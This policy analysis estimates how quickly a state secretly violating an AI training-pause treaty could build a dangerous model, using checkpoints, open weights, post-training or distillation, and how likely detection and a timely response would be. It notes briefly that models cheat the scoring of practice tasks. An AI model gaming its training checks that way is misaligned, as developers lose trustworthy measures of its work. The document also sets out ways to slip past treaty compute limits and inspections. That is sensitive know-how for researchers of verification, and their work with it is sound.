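METR's later report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models are weaker at tasks that require judgment,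 and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This weakness may not prevent models from finding faster training methods, because a computer can automatically check whether a new method reaches the same accuracy with less compute.

A covert project would have trouble reproducing Anthropic's speed-up because it would have to divide its chips between running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the model. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed without an obvious shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims that compute will hold back AI researchers. But a shortage could still appear later, especially if the best new methods work only in larger runs. Such a shortage is more likely for a project with a fixed number of chips than for a company that keeps buying them.

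Ho also leans towards thinking compute is a serious obstacle, but gives about a 15 percent chance that fully automated research would produce a roughly 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. After a gain that large, a single H100 could finish the example run in 165 days.

The violator might not need its own chips for the research. The draft treaty concentrates on training and lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that this would no longer be enough once a model could do a substantial part of AI research, because governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training. METR's findings suggest that some models are already close to that point. A government could use such a model in a declared data centre to improve training methods, while inspectors there looked only for training runs, and then take the results to the hidden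 cluster.

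## Starting from an existing model instead of from nothing

The training times so far are for a violator that starts with random weights. It could instead load a checkpoint and run only the remaining steps. If the checkpoint already contains 90 percent of the example run, the remaining 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 16 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents, instead of 165 for the full run. On 500,000, it would take a little over three days.

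To resume a training run exactly where it stopped, a developer needs the weights, the running averages the training software keeps for each weight (usually two extra numbers), and a record of which data the model has already seen. Companies normally leave out the averages and the data record when they publish a model. Anyone can still train a published model further, but they have to rebuild the averages and supply new data.

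### Where a violator could get a checkpoint

The most convenient checkpoint would come from a run that the agreement interrupted, because the violator would also have the data, the code and the team. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP, and finishing the last tenth of the example run would take 500 times that much. The treaty's ban on training would apply from the first day, but states would have 120 days to register their chips, so inspectors would not yet know where all the chips were. In that time, 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish the last tenth with more than three months to spare, or do almost three-quarters of the run from the beginning.

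A government could also copy a finished model that the agreement lets its companies keep. For the United States or China, that model would be close to the frontier, and the government could recruit the people who built it.

A country without a leading AI company would have to steal such a model or use a published one. A thief who got past the security could send a two-terabyte file over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. The theft could happen years before anyone broke the agreement. But a thief who took only the weights would still lack the training data, the practice tasks and the experience of the team that used them.

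Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are available to every violator.

### How far open weights trail the frontier

Several groups have measured how long open models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. It also tested each model on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight whose questions are private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates over time, including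 one for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| General index, October 2025 | 3 |
| General index, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| US government tests of GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| US government tests of GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| UK government tests of GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 |
| Hacking index, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |

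The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. All the estimates compare release dates. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI training newsletter Interconnects, argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. The best unreleased models are therefore further ahead than the table suggests, and a state could seize those too.

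The lag doesn't measure how much training time open weights save. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report, reports that the base model's initial training used 27 trillion tokens (fragments of text). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the current version uses 40 billion weights per token. If the base model does too, its initial training took 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming six operations per weight for each token. Downloading the model would therefore save a violator about two days of computing on a covert cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about seven months on a cluster of 1,000.

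Training compute is a poor measure of a checkpoint's value, however. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an 86th of the estimate for Grok 4. The two score about the same on Epoch's index, at 148 and 147. From January 2026 onwards, anyone who wanted Grok 4's general abilities could therefore have downloaded Kimi K2.5 instead of doing the 165-day training run.

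### More pre-training on an old base

Cursor, a US company that makes an AI programming tool, built its own model on top of Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team first continued pre-training on a large collection of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

To test whether pre-training helped the later reinforcement learning, the team gave three copies of a smaller open model different amounts of extra pre-training, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also scored higher after reinforcement learning, so the quality of the base model limits what a given amount of reinforcement learning can achieve.

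Continued pre-training can add knowledge that the original developer left out, such as a specialised scientific literature. It can't easily make the model bigger, because the old weights don't fit directly into a larger network. A violator that needs a larger model has to repeat most of the pre-training.

### Reinforcement learning on a fixed base

GLM-5.3 is the clearest public example of large gains from post-training alone. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, because the two share a base model. The last column gives the highest score in Z.ai's comparison with six other leading models.

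| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (work on a command line) | 4.6 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 293 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |

Z.ai ran these tests itself, but outside evidence supports the gain in hacking. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The model improved much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, than on most of the tasks that involve acting on a computer.

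Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. If the developer could not predict how much post-training would improve its own model, treaty inspectors would probably do no better.

GLM-5.2 came out on 22 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 53 days later. Some of the work on GLM-5.3 presumably began before GLM-5.2's release, so the interval is only a rough guide to how long the post-training took.

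SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training accounted for 18 months of gains. On Epoch's index, a late 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 and GPT-5 scores 150. This 21-point gain is more than twice the gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) speculatively estimates that o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that nearly all of it went into GPT-4o's original training. Epoch's equally speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25. If both are right and GPT-5 was built on the same base, the extra training took about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the covert cluster could do in nine days. In that case, OpenAI must have spent most of its 18 months working out what to do, and a violator that already knew would not have to repeat that research.

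### How much compute goes into post-training

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis judged that companies were spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. Cursor has since reported that 85 percent of the compute for Composer 2.5, its next model on the same Kimi base, went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15 percent is Moonshot's original 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, Cursor added about 3.3 × 10^25. That is 330 times the draft treaty's post-training limit, but the covert cluster could do it in only 11 days. Cursor is unusual because it got its base model free, and the leading companies rarely publish how they divide their compute.

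How much a violator gains from more reinforcement learning depends on how performance grows with compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model gets 90 percent of the possible gain at nine times C_mid, and the next tenfold increase in compute adds only about 9 percentage points. The possible gain differs between training methods, and a method that looks better in a small run can turn out worse in a large one. Curves fitted to the early part of a run closely predicted how it ended. A violator could therefore use a short trial to estimate whether its method would improve the model enough,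 before spending weeks on the full run.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the returns from reinforcement learning are poor. He estimated from a chart OpenAI published with o1 that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33 to 66 percent. Letting the model think a hundred times longer raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that better methods have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since.

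Even if Ord is right, a violator could make the first hundredfold increase quickly. The covert cluster would take a little over three days to go from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, but 331 days to make the next hundredfold increase. Poor returns would therefore protect others only if the violator needed the second increase too.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. They test this by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem and counting the problems each solves at least once. If the original model solves as many as the trained one with 64 attempts, the training has mainly improved reliability.

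Several experiments on mathematics and reasoning suggest the same. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on a model with 14 billion weights raised the success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share of problems solved with 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, 2,000 further training steps also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

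Such results occur partly because the model learns only when its attempts at the same problem get different scores. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so ordinary reinforcement learning has no good way to get past the hardest problems. The paper proposes ordering the training tasks so that the model can work up to those problems.

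Reinforcement learning looks better in experiments with agents, which take many steps and use tools. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained to search through documents did better with two attempts than its base model with 16. Cursor's team also found that reinforcement learning improved both Composer 2's average result and its best result from several attempts. But the gain can be small. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave each agent 64 attempts at a set of problems. The trained agent solved 81 percent and the base agent 77 percent.

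Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the tasks. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 80 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts, so the task would almost certainly look impossible in a test with 64 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95 percent, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts. It can then do a task that was practically out of reach before, without having learned any new step. Carrying out a cyberattack or a research project takes many steps, so greater reliability alone could make a harmless model dangerous.

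### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Unlike reinforcement learning, this gives the model being trained worked solutions to problems it could not solve itself. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a study in which learning from a stronger teacher increased the number of problems a model could solve when given many attempts.

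Distillation also takes very little compute. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into a smaller one. Training a model with 32 billion weights this way takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 22 seconds of computation on the covert cluster. Sixteen H100s, which the draft treaty would leave unsupervised, could do it in about 38 hours. The run would also be well below the 10^22 FLOP at which the treaty requires approval.

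The student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on AIME and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. Epoch's Anson Ho concludes that distillation can probably cut compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold. Ho also warns that distilled models may do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind.

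Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so a country that is behind can use it to catch up with the best model it can access, but not to produce the first dangerous model. Interconnects adds that a company can't distil the practice environments used to train a model like GLM-5.3, or the infrastructure for running them at scale.

### Why an hour of arithmetic takes weeks

On paper, the covert cluster could do 10^23 FLOP of post-training in 48 minutes. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, but even at 10 percent utilisation the computation would take under three hours.

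A model with 40 billion active weights uses two operations per weight to write a fragment of text and six more to learn from it, so 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 3 million attempts of 100,000 fragments each. But each attempt takes 33 minutes, as in the earlier example, so in 48 minutes the cluster could finish one round of attempts and part of a second. Nearly all of the 3 million attempts would have to come from the same version of the model, which would have almost no chance to improve and try again. The thousand rounds in the earlier example would still take 23 days.

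Longer tasks make training slower. SiliconANGLE reports that some of GLM-5.3's training tasks took days to complete. If each round lasted two days, 20 rounds would take 40 days. Cursor reduces the waiting by switching to updated weights during an attempt, but each attempt still takes as long as the task requires.

The violator also needs tasks for the model to practise on and a reliable way to score its attempts. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, draws on accounts from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers of how they build such tasks. A major worry was that models cheat the scoring, which developers can prevent only by revising the tasks repeatedly. A large run also uses up many tasks, and Cursor never trained on the same one twice.

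A prepared violator could do most of this before its cluster was ready. Z.ai had AI agents build practice environments for GLM-5.3, and some Chinese companies may be buying environments from the same suppliers as their American rivals. A violator would have much more trouble building practice tasks for biological weapons than for hacking or AI research, because a computer can check whether an attack on a browser works or whether a new training method saves compute, but not whether a newly designed virus would spread.

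Testing takes time too, since a team that finds its model cheating may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The experiments to choose a method can cost more than the run itself. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds this pattern at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. A violator with a proven method could skip many of those experiments, but the rounds of practice would still take weeks. The earlier estimate of a few weeks to two months for post-training therefore seems reasonable even for a very large cluster.

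### Whether existing checkpoints leave any training window

Starting from an existing model could remove almost all of the training time, but only if the base model is already close to dangerous and post-training is enough to make it dangerous. The table shows what the violator in the running example would need in three situations.

| Work left to do | Pre-training | Pre-training plus post-training |
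|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | none | 3–9 weeks |
| The last tenth of pre-training | 16 days | 5–11 weeks |
| A new base model | 165 days | 6–7.5 months |

Developers' decisions suggest that reusing the same base model eventually limits progress. After Composer 2.5, Cursor began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. On the same assumption about the 85 percent, that is about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the covert cluster 128 days. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its problems with pre-training and can scale it up again. Neither company would have much reason to train a new base model if post-training the old one could produce the same gains.

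But these companies want models that are better at almost everything, while a violator may only need one dangerous ability. Interconnects describes GLM-5.3 as probably narrower than the best American models. The model still comes close to them on several programming tests, with about a third as many weights as Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model. Computers can also check many results in programming, hacking and AI research, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning.

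How much training time remains depends on which danger the agreement is meant to prevent. If the danger is an AI that can help someone attack widely used software, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, may already qualify, in which case there is no training time left to count. If it is an AI that can do AI research without human help, an agreement that froze models at the level of late 2026 would probably leave only the weeks or months needed for post-training. If a dangerous model needs a much stronger base than any that exists, most of the 165 days would remain, even for a violator with a stolen frontier model.

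### Capping post-training, securing weights and deleting them

The draft treaty's limit on post-training would have ruled out most of the training that Cursor added to Kimi K2.5. Like the treaty's other compute limits, it would not directly restrain a covert cluster. But it would keep permitted models from getting closer to dangerous capabilities, so a violator would have to start from a weaker model.

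At 35 percent utilisation, sixteen unsupervised H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 207 days. A developer could also evade the limit by doing ten runs just below it, each starting from the previous run's checkpoint, unless inspectors added the runs together. Inspectors would also have to count the chips that generate attempts, as well as those that update the weights. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement-learning job, fewer than a sixth of the chips updated weights, so inspectors who counted only those would allow about six times as much training. Distillation would use too little compute to be noticed in any case.

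Better security can keep thieves away from a company's weights, but it cannot stop a government that controls the company. The draft treaty would also create new copies to protect, because states would have to give the treaty's technical body checkpoints from monitored runs on request. A ban on publishing stronger models would be easier to enforce, since publication is visible to everyone. The ban has to come before a model is released because AISI notes that nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

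Deleting the strongest closed models, as the LessWrong proposal suggests, would move everyone's starting point back to the best open model, a loss of roughly four to ten months of progress on the estimates above. Inspectors could watch a company wipe its drives, read the access logs and interview the staff, but they could not show that nobody had made another copy, because a copy needs no power, gives off no heat and fits in a drawer. A company that serves a model to customers may also store its weights in many data centres, which gives inspectors more places to check and more people to question.

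Deletion could even favour a state that cheats, because a state that destroyed its best model would start any later race from an open one, while a state that hid a copy would start from a frontier model. Deletion would still leave fewer copies to steal, but negotiators should not count it as added breakout time. It is safer to assume that each party still has the best model it ever trained, along with any unfinished training run. If post-training from that starting point would take only two months, the agreement needs another way to provide warning time, such as finding more of the hidden chips.

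## Detection and response against the clock

Finding a covert cluster helps only if there is still time to do something about it. Counting from the day the violator starts to assemble its chips, other states can stop the project if

detection delay + response time < time to a dangerous model

The detection delay ends when someone outside finds the project. The response time runs from then until an action stops or offsets it. Suppose assembly takes 90 days, training 165 and a response 60. Other states then have 195 days from the start of assembly to find the cluster. If they find it on day 200, their response will take effect on day 260, five days after training ends.

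*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warning signs that are "early", meaning they come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning discovery is very likely. The inequality tests only whether a sign is early. The likelihood of discovery depends on what signs the project gives off and for how long.

### What outsiders could notice

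Assembling a secret cluster starts with purchases. Rahman estimates that secretly building a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B under the draft treaty's constraints would cost about $441 million, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost several billion. Spending on that scale leaves customs entries, bank transfers and sales records. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more AI hardware than their declared data centres need. But a violator that uses older or locally made chips would not show up in import records.

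Purchase records also tend to reveal smuggling late. In September 2026, the research organisation C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100s at 2025 prices. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations for nearly 300,000 of the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China. More than half of the smuggled capacity may therefore have left no public trace. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but these investigations mostly identified chips after they had arrived.

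The building is easier to see. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers normally found beside much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. They cite a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Nobody had tried to hide any of the data centres in the sample, so the test shows a best case for searchers.

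Once the chips are running, they also give off heat and draw power around the clock. Infrared images can reveal the heat even when the equipment is out of sight, unless the site is underground or the violator releases the heat somewhere inconspicuous. Power use is harder to interpret, because aluminium smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run day and night. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts, which is about what a cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw. The electricity records would also belong to utilities in the violator's country, so other states would probably have to steal them.

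Power readings are far more useful at a site that inspectors already know. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a meter, installed outside the chips, that is designed to detect training disguised as ordinary use of a model. In its tests, the meter caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model, which would stretch the 165-day run to about 318 days. A violator therefore has a strong reason to train at a hidden site, which has no meter, rather than in a declared data centre.

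A long training run increases the chance of detection through insiders more than through any other source. Builders and suppliers know about the site during assembly, but engineers and operators work there for months during training, and any of them may talk, resign or defect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Financial rewards might help. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that follow from their reports. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016, later received $83 million between them.

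However, a state can confine the staff of a secret cluster to the site, so they may be unable to telephone a regulator as a bank employee in New York can. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with AI researchers for this reason, but these would not reach anyone the violator had kept off the list. Interviewers might still learn that a well-known engineer had stopped turning up to work.

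| Sign | During assembly | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and shipments | Many, but often discovered late | Mostly replacement parts |
| Building and cooling equipment | Appear for the first time | Little change |
| Heat | Little before testing | Continuous |
| Electricity | New connections, then test loads | Continuous and nearly constant |
| Staff | Builders, suppliers, installers | Engineers and operators, for months |

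Assembly produces more that is new in any given month, while operation mainly adds time for a source to come forward.

### Why a suspicion takes time to act on

A satellite image might show a large, well-cooled building that appears on no register, but it won't show what the computers inside are doing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as additional independent information that makes other evidence more credible. Other states would want a second source before accusing anyone, and finding one takes time.

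An inspection would settle the matter faster, if the suspected state allowed it. Rahman cites as a precedent the short-notice inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022, at a rate of 18 a year. At that rate, inspectors could make 12 or 13 visits in 255 days. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China, so inspectors would need very good tips to choose which sites to visit.

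The standard of proof also matters. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity expert, told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that criminal prosecution is a slow way to enforce chip export controls because it requires more proof than civil penalties do. An agreement could similarly allow a credible suspicion to trigger an inspection, but require much better evidence for any action that damaged the suspected state's property.

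Even good evidence has to persuade politicians. Panda and McKeon observe that the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements have been political, though technology has also limited verification. Gan cites a US government assessment of the START nuclear treaty that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. A government that collects information well can still spend two months arguing about what it means.

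Plan A's estimate of how many chips China could divert assumes only that the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence", according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post to the scenario. American officials could therefore strongly suspect a project that the estimate counts as undetected. Their position is better than the estimate implies if they would act on that suspicion, but they might wait until the model was finished if they insisted on unambiguous evidence.

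### The chance of discovery in time

Suppose that outsiders have the same chance of discovering the project in every month that it exists, provided they have not found it already. If the discovery rate is r a month, the chance that the project stays secret for T months is e^(−rT), so

chance of discovery within T = 1 − e^(−rT)

With r = 0.1, the chance is 9.5 percent in the first month and 63 percent over ten months. Nobody has measured r for a covert AI cluster, so 0.1 is only an illustrative assumption.

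The example assumes that the violator takes 90 days to assemble 100,000 H100-equivalents. Training takes another 165 days, and the chance of discovery over the full 255 days is about 57 percent. If the violator instead has five times as many chips and starts from a checkpoint that leaves only a tenth of the training computation to do, assembly still takes 90 days but training takes only a little over three. The chance of discovery over those 93 days is about 26 percent. Either advantage alone would account for most of that drop, with the extra chips lowering the chance to 33 percent and the checkpoint lowering it to about 30 percent.

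Those percentages count a discovery on the last day as a success. If the response takes L months, the discovery has to come before month T − L, and this delay helps the fast project much more than the slow one.

| Response time | Chance of discovery in time, 255-day project | Chance of discovery in time, 93-day project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 26% |
| 30 days | 52% | 19% |
| 60 days | 47% | 10% |
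| 90 days | 42% | 1% |

A government that needs three months to respond has a reasonable chance of stopping the slow project but almost no chance of stopping the fast one. To stop the fast one, it would have to discover the cluster within the first three days of assembly.

Changing several of the assumptions could change these numbers substantially. The table leaves out post-training time. If post-training takes six weeks, the chance of discovery with no allowance for response is 62 percent for the slow project and 36 percent for the fast one. Post-training then takes up most of the fast project's time after assembly. The assumption that 500,000 chips take no longer to install than 100,000 also favors the violator. If installing 500,000 took 180 days, the fast project's chance of discovery before the end of pre-training would rise from 26 to 45 percent.

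A constant rate is the least realistic assumption, because assembly and operation give off different signs. Suppose the rate is 0.2 a month during assembly and 0.05 during training. The slow project's chance of discovery is still about 58 percent and the fast project's is 45 percent, so faster training lowers the violator's risk by only 13 percentage points. If the rates are reversed, because most discoveries come from informants and informants mostly come forward during operation, the chances are 71 percent for the slow project and 16 percent for the fast one. Shorter training could therefore deprive other states of a little warning or most of it, depending on which stage is easier to detect. The evidence on cooling equipment and purchases suggests that assembly is easier to detect, but there is little evidence for sites that someone has tried to hide.

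None of this helps if the violator finished assembling the cluster before anyone was looking. At the original rate, the 165-day run then has a 42 percent chance of being discovered, and the three-day run has about a 1 percent chance. Adding six weeks of post-training to the three-day run would raise its chance to 14 percent.

### A fast, large project or a slow, small one

A larger cluster finishes training sooner but is easier to find. If the discovery rate rose in proportion to the number of chips, these two effects would cancel out during training. A cluster with five times as many chips would train for a fifth of the time at five times the discovery rate, so rT would stay the same. The larger project would still be more exposed during assembly and would leave less time for a response.

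The detection rate probably doesn't rise so smoothly with size. Below about 10 megawatts, a site lacks the cooling equipment that would reveal it. Far above that size, doubling the site may not make it much more conspicuous, since satellites could already see it. A mid-sized cluster may therefore be the worst choice for a violator, which would do better to stay below the threshold or to build as large a cluster as it could and finish quickly.

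The table compares the two options. It assumes a rate of 0.02 a month for a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents and 0.1 a month for the larger sites, with 90 days of assembly in every case.

| Project | Days in total | Chance of discovery | Chance with 60 days left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, whole run | 1,740 | 68% | 67% |
| 10,000 chips, last tenth of the run | 255 | 15% | 12% |
| 100,000 chips, whole run | 255 | 57% | 47% |
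| 500,000 chips, last tenth of the run | 93 | 26% | 10% |

A violator that starts from nothing can hardly use the small site, because four and a half years of training would give outsiders too many chances to detect it. If the violator starts from a nearly complete checkpoint, the small site is less likely to be discovered than the large one, but the difference mostly disappears once other states need two months to respond. A violator would choose the small site if it mainly feared discovery, and might choose the large one if it expected a slow, divided response.

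Inspectors have to prepare both for a small site that nobody finds, where shorter response times do little, and for a large cluster that finishes training before governments agree on what they have seen, where better satellite images do little. A violator could also divide a training run among many sites, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* expects companies to do when power is short. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and chip tracking could still work against this.

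### Gan's model of the response window

All of this treats the violator's decision as given. Gan asks instead how much monitoring would persuade a country not to cheat, and whether both sides would pay for it. The model has a leader and a follower, six months behind, who agree to pause for 36 months. If the follower cheats, the leader's response is to resume its own development. The leader keeps a lead if

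min(D + ℓ, R) < catch-up time

Here D is the detection delay, ℓ is the time needed to restart, and R is the time left in the pause, after which the leader will restart anyway. Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

At the start of the pause, the follower in the main example needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, twice its original lag. Gan gives the follower two sources of progress, its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. The spread of ideas closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. As the follower gets closer to the paused leader, it has less left to copy and relies more on its own slower research.

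The follower's research speeds up during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Computing capacity doubles every six months, and Gan assumes this doubles the pace of research every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating therefore catches up in 8.61 months, and one that waits two years catches up in 5.74 months, although its visible capabilities have not changed while it waits.

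The second half of the model concerns incentives. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if the two end up in an open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. The chance follows the same formula as before, with m for the discovery rate that monitoring achieves and w for the response window, which is the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart:

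1 − e^(−mw) ≥ 0.32, so m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. In Gan's main example, the restart time is zero.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Within the 0.0556 limit? |
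|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The two bounds meet at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Until then, both countries could rationally agree to cooperate and comply, although they could also end up in an open race. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

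Cooperation ends much earlier if the leader responds more slowly. It can be sustained only until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, whereas doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the first day. If the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the baseline cost.

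The dates are not forecasts, because they rest on inputs that Gan calls illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from AI Futures Project's judgments, and no evidence guides the inputs for how much the two countries value survival and control. The calculation fixes the leader's own opportunity to cheat at 12 months. If that opportunity also shrinks as computing capacity grows, the last supportable date can fall to month 12.4. The more robust result is that the time available to answer a violation gets shorter if chips keep accumulating while capabilities stand still.

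Deterrence in the model also leaves a lot of danger. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require monitoring that produces 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times what either country would pay for. Even the rate of 0.1 assumed for the covert cluster would cost each country 2.7, nearly twice the gain from the agreement. With Gan's values, the 57 percent chance of discovery in the running example therefore assumes more monitoring than the countries would pay for.

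Catch-up time covers all the research needed to reach the leader's level, not just one training run. A violator that already knows how to build the model, or that has an almost finished checkpoint, can skip most of that research. Its project would last 8.4 months in the slow version of the running example and 3.1 months in the fast one. If Gan's values applied, the slow project would leave a window longer than the 6.89 months needed to deter, but a two-month response time would use up the margin. The fast project's window would be far too short. The comparison is rough, because finishing one model may be worth more or less to a country than overtaking its rival, but it suggests that a deal could look stable when judged by catch-up time and still fail against a violator that needed only one run.

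### Inspection, renewed development and sabotage

Inspection is the mildest response, and the only one that can clear an innocent suspect. If inspectors find a secret cluster, Koopmanschap and Barten propose monitoring or dismantling it. But the violator controls access to the site, and can dispute the evidence, offer a date next month or send the inspectors to the wrong building while training continues. An agreement could reduce the incentive to stall by requiring a suspected site to shut down until the visit. Infrared images would give some indication of whether it had done so.

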